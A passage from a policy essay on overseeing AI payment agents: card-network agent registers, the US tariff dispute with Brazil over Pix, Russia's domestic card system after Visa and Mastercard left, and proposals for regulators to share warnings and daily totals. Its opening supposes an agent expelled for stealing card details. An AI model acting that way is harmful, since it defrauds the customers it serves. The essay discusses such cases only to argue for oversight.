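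They have also not promised to tell each other when one of them expels an agent. Sharing these warnings could matter more than sharing approvals. It takes Visa some extra time to check an agent that Mastercard has already approved, but customers lose money if Mastercard expels an agent for stealing card details and Visa hears about it a week later.

China's central bank also called for unified rules in August, and Caixin reports that one of its aims was to secure global influence over the technology. A country gains power if other countries adopt a standard that depends on a register it controls. China could order UnionPay to remove an agent, and foreign shops that relied on UnionPay's register would then refuse that agent too. The United States could put similar pressure on Visa. This is a reason to let each country decide for itself whether to accept an agent, even if all of them use the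 same format to identify it.

The companies aren't splitting strictly by country. Ant International, which has Chinese roots, is working with two American networks, while UnionPay is promoting its own protocol. India has not yet approved the UAP, so it has no national agent standard to bring to these talks.

### The American case against Pix

A country can use trade measures to try to change another country's payment system. On 15 July 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) began investigating Brazil under Section 301, a law that lets the United States respond to foreign practices it considers unfair. A year later USTR (2026) announced a 25 per cent tariff on certain Brazilian goods. One of the six complaints included electronic payments, and others concerned ethanol and illegal deforestation.

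Chhangani, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, lists four features of Pix that USTR considers unfair. Large institutions must take part, banking apps must display Pix prominently, individuals pay nothing, and Brazil caps the fees for businesses. USTR also objects that the central bank both operates Pix and regulates its competitors. *US Tariffs Target Brazil's Pix, Raising Stakes for Card Networks* (2026) reports that merchants pay an average of 0.33 per cent for Pix, 1.13 per cent for debit cards and 2.34 per cent for credit cards, which explains the card networks' interest. It also reports that payment companies, not the central bank, set the price for merchants, which seems inconsistent with the complaint about capped fees.

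In August 2025 Brazil sent USTR a 91-page reply arguing that a central bank is a neutral operator and that the Federal Reserve runs a similar service, FedNow. Moraes (2026), in *Brasil rebate críticas ao Pix e pede aos EUA suspensão do tarifaço*, reported a further reply in July, in which Brazil said Pix widens competition and doesn't exclude foreign companies.

Brazil has some good evidence that Pix is open to American companies. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, told USTR that Google was reportedly the largest initiator of Pix payments. India's system is also open to American-owned companies, two of which handled more than 80 per cent of UPI payments at the end of 2025, though USTR has criticised India's payment policies too. But being able to build an app on Pix does little to help Visa, which earns its money by carrying payments.

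The dispute is still getting worse. On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed a 10 per cent tariff on finished Brazilian aircraft and a fixed duty on sugar imported above the US quota. The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026) puts the duty at $0.44 to $0.60 per kilogram. Raw sugar was trading at about $0.40 per kilogram (18 cents a pound), so even the lower duty would exceed the price of the sugar. Brazil called the proposal an attempt to force changes to Pix and other rules, according to Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026). It said it would not yield, and kept open the options of a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and tariffs of its own.

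The proposed US tariffs are not in force. Radar Digital's *US proposes new tariffs and Brazil denounces pressure over Pix* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify any changes to Pix. The public can comment until 30 December, and the US Trade Representative will hold a hearing on 14 January 2027.

Several features of Pix that USTR dislikes would help Brazil oversee AI agents, although USTR's objections are not about agents. Large institutions must take part in Pix, so one rule on agents could reach all of them. Because the central bank writes the rules and runs the system, it can change both within weeks. If Brazil told American AI companies to use Pix or to register their agents with the central bank, the companies could complain to USTR on much the same grounds as the card networks. ProMarket's *The Political Economy of Brazil's Pix Payment System* (2025) predicts that the case will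 set a precedent for which services a central bank may provide exclusively.

Brazil would be in a stronger position if its rules for agents applied equally to Pix and cards. An outside appeals panel would also help. USTR's complaint about the bank's two roles is partly about missing safeguards, and a panel would add one without making Pix more expensive or optional.

An earlier dispute suggests that formal pressure can take many years to work. The United States brought a WTO case in 2010 over China's favourable treatment of UnionPay and won parts of it in 2012. American Express began processing domestic card payments in China only in 2020, and Mastercard in 2024.

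Brazilian banks can also receive conflicting orders. In August 2025 a Supreme Court judge, Flávio Dino, ruled that foreign laws and court orders have no automatic effect in Brazil. The United States had already put sanctions on another of the court's judges, and bne IntelliNews' *Brazil banks caught in US sanctions risk* (2025) reports that the ruling worried banks with US operations. A similar conflict could arise if the US told these banks to block an agent's payments and a Brazilian court told them to continue.

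### What happened when Visa and Mastercard left Russia

Russia's experience shows what a domestic payment system can and can't do when foreign companies withdraw. In March 2014 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks because of US sanctions. Russia responded by creating a national processing company under its central bank, which from 2015 handled domestic payments, including those made with Visa and Mastercard cards.

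Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Their cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad, and their foreign cards stopped working in Russia. But Russians could still use their existing cards at shops inside the country, because a domestic company was already processing those payments.

Apple Pay and Google Pay soon stopped working with Russian bank cards, although the underlying payment system kept running. This is the closest parallel to losing access to foreign AI agents. If OpenAI and Google withdrew their agents from India, UPI would still work and households could go back to entering a PIN, but they would have to do without agents unless Indian companies could offer replacements.

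The domestic system helped much less across borders. Russia had persuaded banks in several countries to accept its card, Mir. In September 2022 the US Treasury warned that banks risked sanctions if they helped Russia expand Mir, and several Turkish banks stopped accepting the card.

The Russian case shows how a domestic payment system can both help and hinder the oversight of agents. A country with its own system can make rules for agents that foreign companies dislike, because shops will still get paid if those companies leave. But that independence also protects a government that ignores a justified warning. If a country let dangerous agents use its domestic system, other countries could keep those agents' payments out of their own systems but could do little to protect the people using that country's system.

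### National control and joint oversight

A country doesn't need its own payment system to have the legal power to regulate agents. The RBI regulates Visa and Mastercard in India as well as UPI. But UPI gives people in India a way to keep paying if a foreign network leaves rather than comply with the rules.

Much of Europe lacks that alternative. International card schemes handled about 61 per cent of card payments in the euro area in 2022, Chhangani writes, and thirteen countries relied on them entirely. If one of those countries wanted stricter limits on agents than the schemes would accept, it could fine the schemes, but shutting them out would mostly hurt its own shops. The European Central Bank is developing a digital euro partly to reduce this dependence, but Chhangani warns that it too could lead to a trade dispute with the United States.

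The case for joint oversight is that the same agent may work in many countries, and each country's regulator sees only a small part of what it does. If a faulty update makes an agent order twice, ten regulators counting repeated payments separately can all miss it, just as 200 separate banks can, even when the combined figures would make it obvious.

The regulators could share their daily totals without sharing any customer's payment records. India requires the RBI's approval before anyone gives payment data to a foreign regulator, which is sensible for personal records but too slow for a warning about a faulty model. The RBI could approve in advance the exchange of daily totals, model versions and the names of agents that a country has blocked for safety reasons.

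A warning shouldn't automatically block the agent everywhere, because during a trade dispute the United States or Brazil might be tempted to call a competitor's agent unsafe. Each country should receive the evidence and decide for itself, perhaps pausing only payments that the customer hasn't confirmed.

Individual disputes need a separate agreement, because an investigator has to see what the customer asked the agent to do. With the customer's consent, the regulator in the customer's country could ask its counterpart in the AI company's country to obtain only the disputed conversation. The company should have to preserve that conversation as soon as the request arrives, since it may otherwise delete its logs before the customer's time to complain runs out.
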